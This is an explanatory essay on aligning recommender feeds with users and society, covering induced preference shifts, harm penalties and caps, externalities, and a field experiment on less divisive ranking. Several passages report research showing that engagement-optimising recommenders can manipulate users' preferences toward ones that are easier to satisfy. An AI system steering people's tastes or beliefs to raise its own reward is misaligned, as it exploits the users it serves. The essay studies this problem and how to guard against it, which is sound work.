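The platform could instead give the user's instruction priority, as Bonsai and Compass do when they remove unwanted posts. This respects what she said she wanted when no clip was playing. But she can't see the language model's mistakes. If it wrongly classes an interview with a film director as gossip, she never learns that she missed it. She also can't show that her tastes have changed, because the clips she would now watch have been removed.

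Asking her again at the right moment would settle what she meant. Barua and colleagues found that people readily answered questions inside the feed, and Bonsai's participants wanted to give feedback on the spot. But if the question appears during the fourth gossip clip, she will be answering while she enjoys gossip. Her answer is more likely to reflect what she wanted when she made the request if the platform asks at the start of Tuesday's session. Frequent questions would also annoy people, and a platform could use them to wear a user down until she withdrew the request.

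Requests could also expire. This suits "less election news", which stops being useful after the election, and it protects people from instructions they have forgotten. It works badly when someone is trying to change a habit, such as reading gossip, because after a month the gossip returns and the user has to notice and write the request again. In the Compass trial, one of the participants who received no prompts forgot within ten days that the system existed.

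The best default is probably for the instruction to override her behaviour in setting how much gossip she sees. The platform might allow one gossip clip in every 50, for example, and use her behaviour to choose which one. Watching that clip to the end would not raise the limit. If she searched for gossip or followed an account that posts it, the platform would ask her at the start of a later session whether the request still stands. She would also need a list of her requests, with an end date on any she meant to be temporary. An engagement-maximising company would lose some watch time by doing this, most of it from the users who find gossip hardest to resist.

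## When the recommender changes what people want

A user who asks for less gossip may stop minding it after months of gossip clips, and her request would then no longer be a good guide to what she wants. Her clicks, survey answers and written instructions would all agree, but the platform would have satisfied her preferences partly by changing them.

A *preference shift* is a change in what a user wants, caused by what the recommender shows her. If such shifts happen, the instruction "satisfy the user's preferences" is incomplete, because it could refer to the preferences she started with, those she ends up with, or those she would have had without the recommender.

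### Why a predictable user is worth more

Suppose a recommender shows a user 100 clips a month for two months. At any moment she is in the mood for either cookery or gossip, and she clicks only if the clip matches her mood. At first she wants cookery 60 percent of the time. A month of nothing but cookery doesn't change her tastes, but after a month of nothing but gossip she wants gossip 90 percent of the time.

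| Clips shown | Clicks in month 1 | Clicks in month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery in both months | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Gossip in both months | 40 | 90 | 130 |

A system that maximises only the current month's clicks starts with cookery. One that maximises the two-month total starts with gossip, because this loses 20 clicks in the first month but gains 30 in the second. The system gains because the user's moods become easier to predict, and she needn't enjoy gossip any more than she enjoyed cookery when she was in the mood for it.

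A recommender can change what people want without anyone at the company intending it. Many platforms use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of recommendations bring the most engagement over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that such software has an incentive to move people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The paper also says nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

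Making the system plan less far ahead removes the incentive in this example, but it can create others. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but makes people trust the feed less over time, so a system that considers only immediate clicks will keep showing it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

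### Penalising shifts that go too far

The 2022 paper proposes that platforms estimate how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before they release it. A model estimates each user's current preferences from the record of what she saw and chose. The designer has to assume a formula for how people choose between items. The model uses this formula to predict the user's next choice from her estimated preferences, and it learns from its errors. The platform can then simulate the new recommender. The recommender picks some items, the model predicts a choice, and the platform adds both to the user's history and repeats the process.

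The platform also has to judge the shifts it predicts. Carroll and colleagues pick a few shifts that they trust to be fairly harmless, without trying to define a good one. These shifts define a *trust region* within which they consider the recommender's behaviour safe. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the change that would occur if she received random recommendations, which they call a natural preference shift and use to approximate having no recommender.

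The new system is then trained to increase the sum of three quantities: engagement, the value of the chosen items according to the user's initial preferences, and their value according to her natural preferences. The penalty grows with the size of the preference shift, so the trust region has no sharp boundary.

In the example, suppose random clips would have left the user equally interested in cookery and gossip in the second month. We can approximate the two extra quantities by counting the clicks the same feed would get if she had those tastes.

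| Clips shown | Actual clicks | With her initial tastes | With her natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery in both months | 120 | 120 | 110 | 350 |
| Gossip in both months | 130 | 80 | 90 | 300 |

Gossip wins on clicks alone, but cookery wins on the sum.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences to check the estimates. They made users with certain preferences choose less randomly, which gave a recommender an incentive to shift users toward those preferences.

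| Average total per user | No penalty, short-sighted | No penalty, long-run | Penalty, long-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run system drove users' preferences into one narrow region, and the short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty largely prevented this. It also reduced engagement by 30 percent, although the paper describes the loss as slight. The penalised system got less engagement than the short-sighted one.

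These systems learned from the simulated users directly. A real platform would have to train on its own model of users, and when the researchers did this, the penalised system performed almost as well. The model was less reliable for detecting a harmful system. It estimated the unpenalised long-run system's value, judged by natural preferences, at 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09, though it still ranked that system below the penalised one.

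The simulations show that the method can work if real users resemble the simulated ones. They can't show how often real recommenders shift preferences, because the researchers built an incentive to do so into the test. Nor can they show that the penalty makes people better off, because the researchers scored the penalised system on the quantities they had trained it to raise. The model also estimates whatever explains a user's next choice. If she chooses on impulse, the method will protect her initial impulses from change, regardless of what she would want on reflection.

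### When a penalty for harm does nothing

A platform could instead include harm in the ranking objective. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors work at Meta, shows that in some cases this has no effect.

In their model the platform never recommends anything harmful. But a user who turns down its recommendations picks something from everything available anywhere, including harmful items, with probabilities that depend on her tastes. The platform tries to maximise

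chance of a click − λ × chance of a harmful choice

where λ is the weight it gives to harm.

Suppose the platform can recommend either an action film, which this user would accept 75 percent of the time, or a nature documentary, which she would accept 67 percent of the time. If she rejects the recommendation and looks elsewhere, there is a 20 percent chance that she picks something harmful. The chance of harm is then 0.25 × 0.2, or 5 percent, with the action film and 0.33 × 0.2, or 6.6 percent, with the documentary. The action film has both a higher acceptance rate and a lower chance of harm, so it scores higher however large λ is.

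Chee and colleagues prove that whenever preferences are fixed, the best policy is ordinary *top-k* ranking, which recommends the k items the user is most likely to choose, because every click keeps her away from harmful material. This depends on the model's assumption that she might otherwise choose harmful material. A click doesn't protect a user who would otherwise have been studying for an exam.

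The result changes if people's tastes move toward what they watch. Suppose action films gradually give the user a taste for extreme violence, and documentaries do the opposite.

| In the long run | Accepts the recommendation | Picks something harmful when she looks elsewhere | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action film | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Documentary | 75% | 10% | 2.5% |

The action film still gets more clicks, but the documentary is now the better recommendation whenever λ is above about 0.67.

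A search for the best policy can fail badly if it alternates between choosing the best recommendations for the user's current tastes and working out how those recommendations will change her tastes. The first step treats her tastes as fixed, so it always chooses the top-k list, and λ never affects the outcome. In the example, it would choose the action film every round. Chee and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. Their own method adjusts the recommendations in small steps and calculates at each step how the user's long-run tastes would respond.

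They tested it on tastes estimated from real film ratings, with simulated changes in taste. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. For science fiction, compared with a top-k ranking based on users' original tastes, their method reduced the chance of a harmful choice from 5.4 to 3.7 percent and raised clicks from 75 to 81 percent. For fantasy films, it barely beat the alternating method. The paper's largest reported improvement, 77 percent, is relative to recommending films at random.

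The method does well because it steers people toward tastes that are safe and easy to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty would count against that steering. Choosing between the two approaches requires a standard for which shifts in taste are acceptable.

### Opera, gambling and a political conversion

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight such standards and find fault with all of them. Some reward a system for influencing people in ways they would object to, and others are so cautious that often the only acceptable system is one that does nothing.

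An example from Carroll and colleagues shows why numbers alone can't settle whether a recommender's influence is desirable. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him. But it converts him, and each later one is worth 100. A system that adds up his satisfaction at each moment breaks even on the second video and comes out ahead on the third. If the videos were operas, the same numbers would fit a man who dislikes his first opera and enjoys every later one. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind a set of numbers can make the same influence seem desirable.

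Suppose a streaming service keeps playing opera to a woman who dislikes it, and she comes to love it. A video app shows a football fan clips of betting tips, and within a year he gambles most nights. A news feed leads a voter to switch to an opposing party.

| Standard | Opera | Gambling | Political conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier view | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
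| The person's later view | Acceptable | Acceptable unless he regrets it | Acceptable |
| What would have happened without the system | Suspect | Suspect, unless he was already sliding | Suspect, unless she was already changing her mind |
| Meta-preferences | Acceptable if she wanted broader tastes | Unacceptable if he wanted not to gamble | Depends on how she was persuaded |

The earlier view protects the football fan, but it keeps everyone's tastes and opinions from changing. It can also make people miserable. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

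Judging a recommender by people's later views allows for growth, but it also rewards the system for producing people who approve of what it did to them. The voter would approve of her conversion whichever party she had joined. The gambler may approve until he runs out of money. Asking him after a month away from the app would give a better answer, but we would probably learn little by waiting a month to ask the voter.

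One could require both views to agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a strict version, in which a system is acceptable only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This rules out the gambling and the conversion, and it allows the opera only if the listener didn't much mind the early evenings.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened anyway is useful because a platform can estimate the difference, for example by giving some users a different feed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) measure the gap at each point in time between a person's expected preferences with and without the system, and limit both the size of the gap and its total over time. Oddly, a lasting interest can add more to the total than a brief craze. A love of opera that puts someone 5 points from her baseline for twelve months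 adds 60 points, while a two-month craze of 20 points adds only 40, although the limit on any single gap might catch the craze.

The comparison also assumes the baseline is acceptable. If the football fan was already developing a gambling habit because of his friends, a system that left him alone would pass, and one that helped him stop would appear to be interfering. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention fails in cases of addiction. They suggest that the right baseline varies, and an educational system might be compared with a human tutor.

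A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. The football fan may enjoy betting clips and still not want to become a gambler. The voter might be willing to have her mind changed by good arguments, but not by a feed that hid one side. This is the only one of the four standards that applies to how she was persuaded as well as to the result, so it can allow one change of mind and rule out another that leads to the same view.

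It is also hard to apply. Many people have never considered how they would like their politics to change, and a platform can't easily tell an argument that convinced someone from one that wore them down. Meta-preferences can shift too, as when a gambler stops wishing he didn't gamble. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that the mathematics in the 2024 paper can express meta-preferences only indirectly.

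Kanwal and Tran use the term for five constraints on how a system may change people. Besides the limit on influence, two others require that the person endorse the result and that the system not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences. The rule about errors would rule out betting clips that misstate the odds and a conversion that rests on invented crime figures. But Kanwal and Tran chose these constraints themselves and haven't tested them, and a user's own meta-preferences might differ.

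For these three cases, the most workable approach is probably to ask people early on which changes they would welcome, and use the comparison with another feed to detect when a change is under way. The platform could then ask again after a break. This approach doesn't address whether the voter's conversion harms anyone else, which needs a separate constraint.

### Values in place of preferences

Some researchers think the problem is the concept of a preference itself. A preference ordering records that someone ranks one thing above another but not why, so a change of mind and a successful manipulation can look the same. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing preferences with "thick models of value", which record what a person cares about, her reasons, and how her values fit together. They also object to storing values as plain text, because a sentence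 such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what helpfulness requires in a new situation. Many of the instructions people write for their feeds have the same problem.

One such method defines values as the things a person pays attention to when she makes a meaningful choice, leaving out whatever is only a means to something else. A language model interviews people to find these values. If a platform used this method for its feed, the interview might show that the football fan cares about the tension of a close match and about having something to discuss with his brother. The platform could then look for clips that offer these things, and it would have no particular reason to show him betting tips.

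The approach also offers a test for preference shifts. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value may be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or explains how to balance two values that conflict. Suppose the voter used to judge policies only by their effect on workers and now also considers their effect on future generations. She can say what her old view left out. If she can only repeat the other party's slogans, the feed may have worn her down. But people are good at inventing reasons for a change after it happens, and a language model that conducts the interview could suggest some. Edelman and colleagues say that distinguishing genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation is an open problem.

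They describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. In the main example, Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed a representative sample of Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult personal questions, and 89 percent agreed that the process and its outcome were fair. This suggests that people accept the method, but it doesn't show that a feed built on it would serve them better. An interview also takes users far more effort than a settings page, which few of them open.

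A platform would also have to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values such as love and community from tastes, fads and addictions. The distinction helps with gambling, but a love of opera is also a taste. An opera lover could probably explain what she finds in it, while someone who likes silly videos because they are silly might have nothing to add.

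## Collective harm as a constraint on ranking

A feed could match its user's considered preferences exactly and still harm other people. If it shows her a false claim about a vaccine and she passes it on, her neighbours may skip the vaccine and catch the disease. Economists call an effect of one person's consumption on others an *externality*. Some researchers therefore want platforms to limit the harm their rankings do to others, as well as serve each user's preferences.

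### Effects that fall on others

The argument has three premises:

1. Some effects of what a feed shows one person fall on other people.
2. No user's preferences about her own feed fully count those effects, however well informed and reflective she is.
3. An objective built only from such preferences leaves out whatever they don't count.

If all three are true, a platform that ranks only by its users' preferences ignores part of the harm it does.

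Traffic is a simple example of the first premise, because someone who follows a good recommendation across town slows everyone else on the road. In Uğurel and Yabe's simulation of outings, even an "Oracle" that ranked places by each person's utility left some people worse off than with no recommender, partly because it ignored congestion.

Similarly, Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking made readers feel worse about the opposing political side, and some of the harm falls on the people on that side. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, point out that a user may care only about her own part of the outcome. Groups can listen to different music, such as electro-house and indie folk, without harm, but if large groups never see each other's views on important political questions, they may be unable to hold a meaningful debate,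 even though each person is content with her own feed.

False health claims can spread from person to person. Suppose each believer convinces 0.8 other people on average. One new believer then leads to five believers, including her (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on). If the ranking raises the average to 0.9, the total doubles to ten. At 1 or above, the claim keeps spreading until there is no one left to convince. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) studies a theoretical version of this process, in which AI systems also retrain on what people post, and finds that a single mathematical condition determines whether collective knowledge stays stable. A well-informed user would reject the false claim for her own sake, but if she considers only her own health, she leaves out the nine other people the platform may have led to believe it.

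A shopper's purchase can harm others even if she knows exactly what she is buying and never regrets it. Suppose a shop can recommend two heaters, and she would be $10 better off with the first. Over its lifetime, the first heater emits 200 kilograms more carbon dioxide than the second, which does $20 of damage at $100 a tonne. Ranking by her preferences puts the first heater on top, even though buying it would leave everyone $10 worse off overall. A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would make her prefer the second heater, so the shop would not need a separate limit on emissions. But recommenders may also affect whether such taxes exist. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, argues that engagement-driven algorithms can spread false and polarizing content, which may weaken the political will for environmental policy.

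### Users who care about others

One objection to the second premise is that people do care about others. If a user's considered preferences include that concern, an objective built from them might already count the harm.

A user who cares about other people may still choose a feed that harms them if she cares too little. Suppose a million people use a platform. A hostile feed is worth 1 unit to the user who chooses it, but does 3 units of damage, shared equally among all million users. A self-interested user chooses the hostile feed because her own share of the damage is only three millionths of a unit. If everyone does the same, each user gains 1 unit and loses 3. A user who cares about each stranger a tenth as much as about herself counts 0.3 units of damage, so she chooses it too. She would refuse only if she gave each stranger more than a third of the weight she gives herself.

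A perfectly impartial user would refuse the hostile feed, so the second premise is a claim about what people are like, and it could be false of some of them. But even the selfish users in this example would gain from a rule that stopped everyone from taking that feed. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, argue that the behaviour a recommender observes rarely expresses a wish for collective benefits like this. People may want online debate to support democracy, but they can't express that by clicking. Ranking by individual engagement therefore tends to reproduce collective failures that most users would have rejected in advance.

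A platform could ask users how much hostility anyone's feed should contain. Their answers would still be preferences, and could include concern for others, but they would be preferences about a rule for everyone. That makes them a better basis for limiting the whole ranking than for scoring posts for one user.

Such a survey would still miss people who don't use the platform and, for harms like emissions, people who aren't yet born. Some users also think their opponents deserve hostility, and they won't see it as harm however long they reflect. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what participants said they wanted, attacks on the participants' opponents were about as common as in Twitter's own ranking.

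### Penalties, caps and shadow prices

If a platform can measure a harm, it can subtract λ times that harm from each post's score, much as in Chee and colleagues' model. The platform chooses λ for this *weighted penalty*, which determines how much harm the feed contains. With a *hard constraint*, the platform instead sets the most harm the feed may contain and ranks posts to maximise value within that limit. The limit's *shadow price* is the value the platform loses, at the margin, by tightening it by one unit.

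We can apply both to the four posts in the invented feed. Suppose a model rates each post's hostility from 0 to 1.

| Post | Engagement score | Predicted "worth my time" | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Friend's news | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Comic clip | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

If the platform maximises engagement, the quarrel fills the top slot on every visit, and mean hostility in that slot is 0.9. If the operator caps mean hostility at 0.2, the most engaging mix shows the quarrel on 22 percent of visits and the friend's news on the other 78 percent. Mean hostility is then 0.22 × 0.9, or about 0.2, and average engagement falls from 1.40 to 0.97.

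Each time the platform shows the quarrel instead of the friend's news, it gains 0.55 of engagement and adds 0.9 of hostility. The shadow price is therefore 0.55/0.9, or 0.61. Tightening the cap from 0.20 to 0.19 would reduce engagement by about 0.006.

A penalty with λ = 0.61 reduces the quarrel's score to 0.85, the same as the friend's news. With a smaller λ the quarrel fills the slot every time, and with a larger one it never appears, so no penalty reliably produces a hostility of 0.2 for this user. On a platform with millions of users, the switch happens at a different λ for each user, so total hostility falls more gradually as λ rises. The operator still has to experiment to find out how much hostility remains under a given penalty.

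The cap has no effect if the platform ranks by what this user would say is worth her time. The explainer comes first and its hostility is only 0.1, so the shadow price is zero. But suppose a second user has the same preferences, except that there is a 0.9 chance she would call the quarrel worth her time. Without a cap, the platform would show her the quarrel on every visit.

| What the ranking maximises under the cap | Quarrel | Friend's news | Explainer | Shadow price |
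|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 22% | 78% | 0% | 0.61 |
| First user's stated preference | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Second user's stated preference | 12.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0.125 |

The two losses are in different units. Rescaling the engagement scores to run from 0 to 1, as before, lowers the first loss to 0.44, still well above 0.125. In this example, a ranking based on stated preference gives up less to protect other people. The cap is still necessary, because the second user wants the quarrel and would say so in any survey.

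The operator also has to decide what the cap applies to. A cap of 0.2 on each post would exclude the quarrel and reduce engagement to 0.85. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, consider the same choice for fairness between users and between creators. They favour a penalty in the objective, which the system balances against engagement over time, because enforcing fairness at every step may greatly reduce engagement in the short term. But an annual cap on average hostility would let a platform show harmless posts for eleven months and quarrels in the month before an election.

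A cap can also apply to all users together. If the platform has one user of each kind and ranks by stated preference, the first user's mild feed allows the platform to show the second user the quarrel on 25 percent of visits instead of 12.5 percent. A shared cap makes sense for carbon emissions, where only the total matters, but less so if a person who sees a great deal of hostility becomes dangerous, because the platform can concentrate the hostility on the people who want it most.

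The harm a post does can also depend on who sees it. *First, do no harm* (2026), which deals with content that may encourage suicide, varies the reward or penalty according to the user's vulnerability. A language model assesses the content beforehand, so the platform doesn't have to hand the ranking itself to an opaque model.

### Keeping creators on the platform

Users also affect one another by keeping content providers in business. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models a platform whose providers leave unless enough users see their work. When a provider leaves, the users who liked it best lose it, even though they did nothing to drive it away.

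In one example, a platform has six users and three providers, and each provider needs two users per period to stay. Four users have a perfect match worth 2. The other two, whom we can call Ana and Ben, are almost indifferent between two providers. For illustration, we can say each gets 1.1 from the better match and 0.9 from the other.

An ordinary recommender gives everyone their best match, for a total of 10.2. But one provider attracts only a single user, Cleo, so it leaves. Cleo gets nothing from the two remaining providers, and the total drops to 8.2 in every later period. The platform can prevent this by sending Ben to Cleo's provider, and sending Ana to Ben's old one so that it doesn't leave either. Ana and Ben lose 0.2 each, Cleo keeps her 2, and the total is 9.8 in every period.

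The general method, *constrained matching*, maximises users' total utility while allowing the platform to recommend a provider only if it sends that provider enough users to keep it on the platform. Finding the exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the platform grows, so Mladenov and colleagues solve a simpler problem and round the result. In simulations where some topics were much more popular than others, their method kept an average of 42 providers, compared with 34 for an ordinary recommender. Users' average welfare was −3.40, compared with −5.68 under the ordinary recommender, on a scale where 0 is the best possible.

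Maximising total welfare can harm individual users. In another of the paper's examples, with the same small gap filled in, saving a provider raises total welfare only from 5.4 to 5.5 but increases the largest loss to any one user from 0.1 to 0.8. Mladenov and colleagues therefore let the operator subtract λ times the largest individual loss from the objective. The system then has a hard constraint that keeps providers on the platform and a weighted penalty that discourages large losses to any one user.

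This work qualifies the third premise of the externality argument. If a platform adds up all its users' utilities over a long enough period, it can count the harm users do to one another without considering anything beyond their preferences. Ana and Ben would never have asked for their new matches, but those matches raise the total. The sum still leaves out people who don't use the platform. The simulations also assume that the platform knows exactly what everyone likes and how many users each provider needs.

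### The claim that feeds raise catastrophic risk

Some writers think recommenders have a much larger externality, which is to make a global catastrophe more likely, though they don't expect a feed to cause one by itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) hypothesizes that some effects AI already has are *existential risk factors*. The term comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, and means something that may not destroy humanity's long-term potential itself but raises the chance that something else will, or makes us less able to respond. A common example is a war between great powers, which could push countries to develop worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count disinformation and extreme polarization among the harms that technology companies cause.

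In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) presents an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which a series of minor disruptions could gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to shared knowledge. AI produces more content than people can check, and personalised feeds leave them with fewer facts in common. Systems that each do little damage could together make a society unable to form accurate beliefs about the dangers it faces.

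Another version of the claim concerns values. Lamerton's *Recommender Alignment for Lock-In* defines lock-in as some feature of the world, usually a bad one, staying fixed for a long time, as under a lasting totalitarian regime. In the paper's argument, a user who slightly prefers one side of a question engages with it more, so the recommender shows her more of it, including more extreme and persuasive versions. Eventually she sees little of the other side and forgets the details of its case. Ideologies that discourage criticism do well in these conditions because criticism rarely reaches their followers. If one of them became dominant, it could block moral and intellectual progress.

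Feeds that confirm different views for different people don't obviously lead to one ideology for everyone. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which is mainly about language models, calls recommender echo chambers the closest analogy to the lock-in it describes. But it associates personalised recommendations with polarization, whereas it predicts that language models will cause lock-in across whole groups. A polarized society may be worse at handling a crisis, but it hasn't settled on a single set of values.

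The early steps of these arguments have better evidence than the later ones. Milli and colleagues showed that an engagement ranking can select more hostile posts than a chronological one. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites their study for the stronger claim that recommenders have measurably increased polarization and damaged shared knowledge, but the study measured people's immediate reactions, not lasting change. Lazar and colleagues call the rigorous evidence on recommenders' effects mixed. Lamerton concedes that the evidence on polarization is inconclusive, and cites a study in which YouTube amplified extreme content but Reddit and Gab did not. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, listed political radicalization among the side effects of recommenders, then added a note in 2021 that the evidence for such harms was "quite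 weak and speculative". Field experiments on less divisive feeds test the link with polarization more directly.

None of these works measures how much a more polarised or misinformed public raises the chance of catastrophe. The nearest substitute is expert opinion, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts placed false information among the five most severe risks over the next five years. However, it wasn't one of the five risks they gave more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical precautions. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies.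 The category also covers false information from any AI system, so the figures don't isolate the effect of recommenders.

Defenders of the claim can reply that strong evidence may arrive too late. *Solipsistic Superintelligence* appeals to the Collingridge dilemma: by the time a technology's effects are undeniable, people depend on it and changing it is expensive. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that when the possible loss is enormous, even slightly reducing its probability is worth a great deal. These are good reasons to act before the evidence is complete, but only if we know which action lowers the risk. Vendrov and Nixon warn that a feed designed to reduce anger could also suppress justified anger, such as anger at the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina. A public that hears fewer complaints about poor preparation may be less ready for the next disaster. The catastrophic-risk argument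 is therefore a reason to study these effects and to try limits that are easy to reverse, but it is too speculative to determine how strict a limit should be.

### Where to set the limit

The cap of 0.2 can't be derived mathematically, but the shadow price shows what a particular cap implies. With engagement as the objective, tightening the cap is worthwhile only if removing a unit of hostility is worth more than 0.61 to everyone else. An operator should tighten the cap if they think the harm is much greater than that, and relax it if they think the harm is much smaller.

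This calculation depends on an accurate measure of harm. Stray and colleagues list turning a value into a metric among the main difficulties of the field. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) describes recommenders that associate posts promoting eating disorders with posts about recovering from them. A strict limit based on such a system could hide the recovery posts from people who need them. When the errors are fairly small, the operator can leave a margin of safety, as Mladenov and colleagues suggest for the number of users each provider needs. If the true hostility of a feed might be 0.05 higher than its score, the operator could set the cap at 0.15, which would reduce engagement by about 0.03, or 3 percent. A margin doesn't help when the system confuses opposite kinds of post, because a tighter cap then removes more of the posts that should stay.

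People may also disagree about whether something is a harm at all. One user may see a post as hostile, while another sees it as overdue criticism of a corrupt minister. Lamerton warns against interventions that suppress disagreement, and against leaving control of content to a central authority with interests of its own. It would help to define hostility more narrowly. A platform could count insults aimed at people for their political identity, but not anger at something a politician has done. It could then ask people from opposing parties to label the same posts, and apply the cap only to posts that both sides call hostile. This would miss some harmful posts, but would make it harder for either side to use the cap against the other.

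Some harms don't appear in any single post. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) imagines a city government's recommender for civic information. Each recommendation may be reasonable, but residents gradually see less from outside their own groups, and groups that rarely click become less visible to everyone else. Scoring posts for hostility would not detect this. The paper proposes mapping such risks before launch, adding constraints on diversity and exposure, and having an oversight body review the use of engagement as an objective. Boutilier and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding some overlap in what different groups see. Overlap is easy to measure, but it is only a proxy for the quality of public debate.

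An ordinary A/B test may also underestimate a collective harm. If half the people in a town get a less hostile feed, they still talk to neighbours who have the old one, so the two groups influence each other and the measured difference shrinks. The platform could instead change the feed for whole towns and compare them with towns that keep the old one. This needs many more users, and it can't detect effects that spread across a country.

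For harms that build up slowly, Kasirzadeh suggests basing a critical threshold on risk assessment, past cases, expert agreement and regular monitoring, but she doesn't propose a value. In the health example, raising the number of people each believer convinces from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five believers for each original one, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. A platform that waited for a large effect would therefore act just as the claim was about to spread without limit. It would be safer to set a cautious limit well below that point, test it in some towns, and publish in advance what result would lead the platform to tighten or remove it. The European Union already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, but this duty doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

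## What field experiments on less divisive feeds found

Milli and colleagues rebuilt people's timelines, including a version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, but nobody browsed the rebuilt timelines. To learn whether a less divisive feed changes people, researchers have to alter the feeds people use every day. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this for 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X, over six months around the 2024 presidential election.

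The experiment's main target was *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives her own side 80 and the other side 35 has a gap of 45 degrees.

### Five ways to change a feed

Several of the methods in the experiment rely on *bridging-based ranking*, which favours posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. Suppose a model predicts how Democrats and Republicans would rate the value of two posts from 1 to 5. The first post gets 5 from Democrats and 1 from Republicans, and the second gets 3 from both. Both posts average 3, so a system that averages everyone's ratings would rank them equally. A bridging score that takes the lower of the two ratings gives the first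 post 1 and the second 3. X's Community Notes, which attaches users' corrections to posts, uses a similar principle.

A ranker can also look for bridging content by scoring posts higher when their writing shows traits such as curiosity and compassion. The two approaches can rank the same post differently, because a compassionate post may still appeal to only one party.

The team chose three methods through a competition that academics judged, and picked the first two below itself:

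- *Uprank Bridging* reorders posts and comments by their average score for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity, using classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* does the same but subtracts points for qualities such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy expectations about a party, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
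- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model rates at least 3 out of 5 for both parties.
- *Add News* inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political range, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 percent of the feed.

The first two methods can rank the same posts differently. Suppose a furious post about a sister who lost her health insurance averages 0.5 on the good traits and 0.4 on the bad ones, while a friend's holiday news averages 0.3 and 0. Uprank Bridging ranks the furious post first. Subtracting the bad average from the good one leaves the furious post with 0.1 and the holiday news with 0.3, so the holiday news ranks first.

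Participants installed a browser extension that sent the top posts of each feed, up to 50 at a time, to the researchers' server, where the feed could be changed. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order, so any delay affected everyone equally. As with the value sliders for X, the platform's engagement ranking had already selected the posts, so the experiment tested a step added after that ranking rather than a feed built from scratch.

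### What changed

Across the five methods, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05) on an index that combines the thermometer gap with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.004 to 0.05, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The thermometer gap alone shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The paper's abstract reports this drop alongside the significant result, but the drop itself is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

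About half of the change on the index came from people warming to the other side, and half from people cooling toward their own. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. Cooling toward one's own side may not be a benefit, since the gap would also close if everyone came to dislike both parties. But participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general (p < 0.05), which is some evidence against a general rise in dislike.

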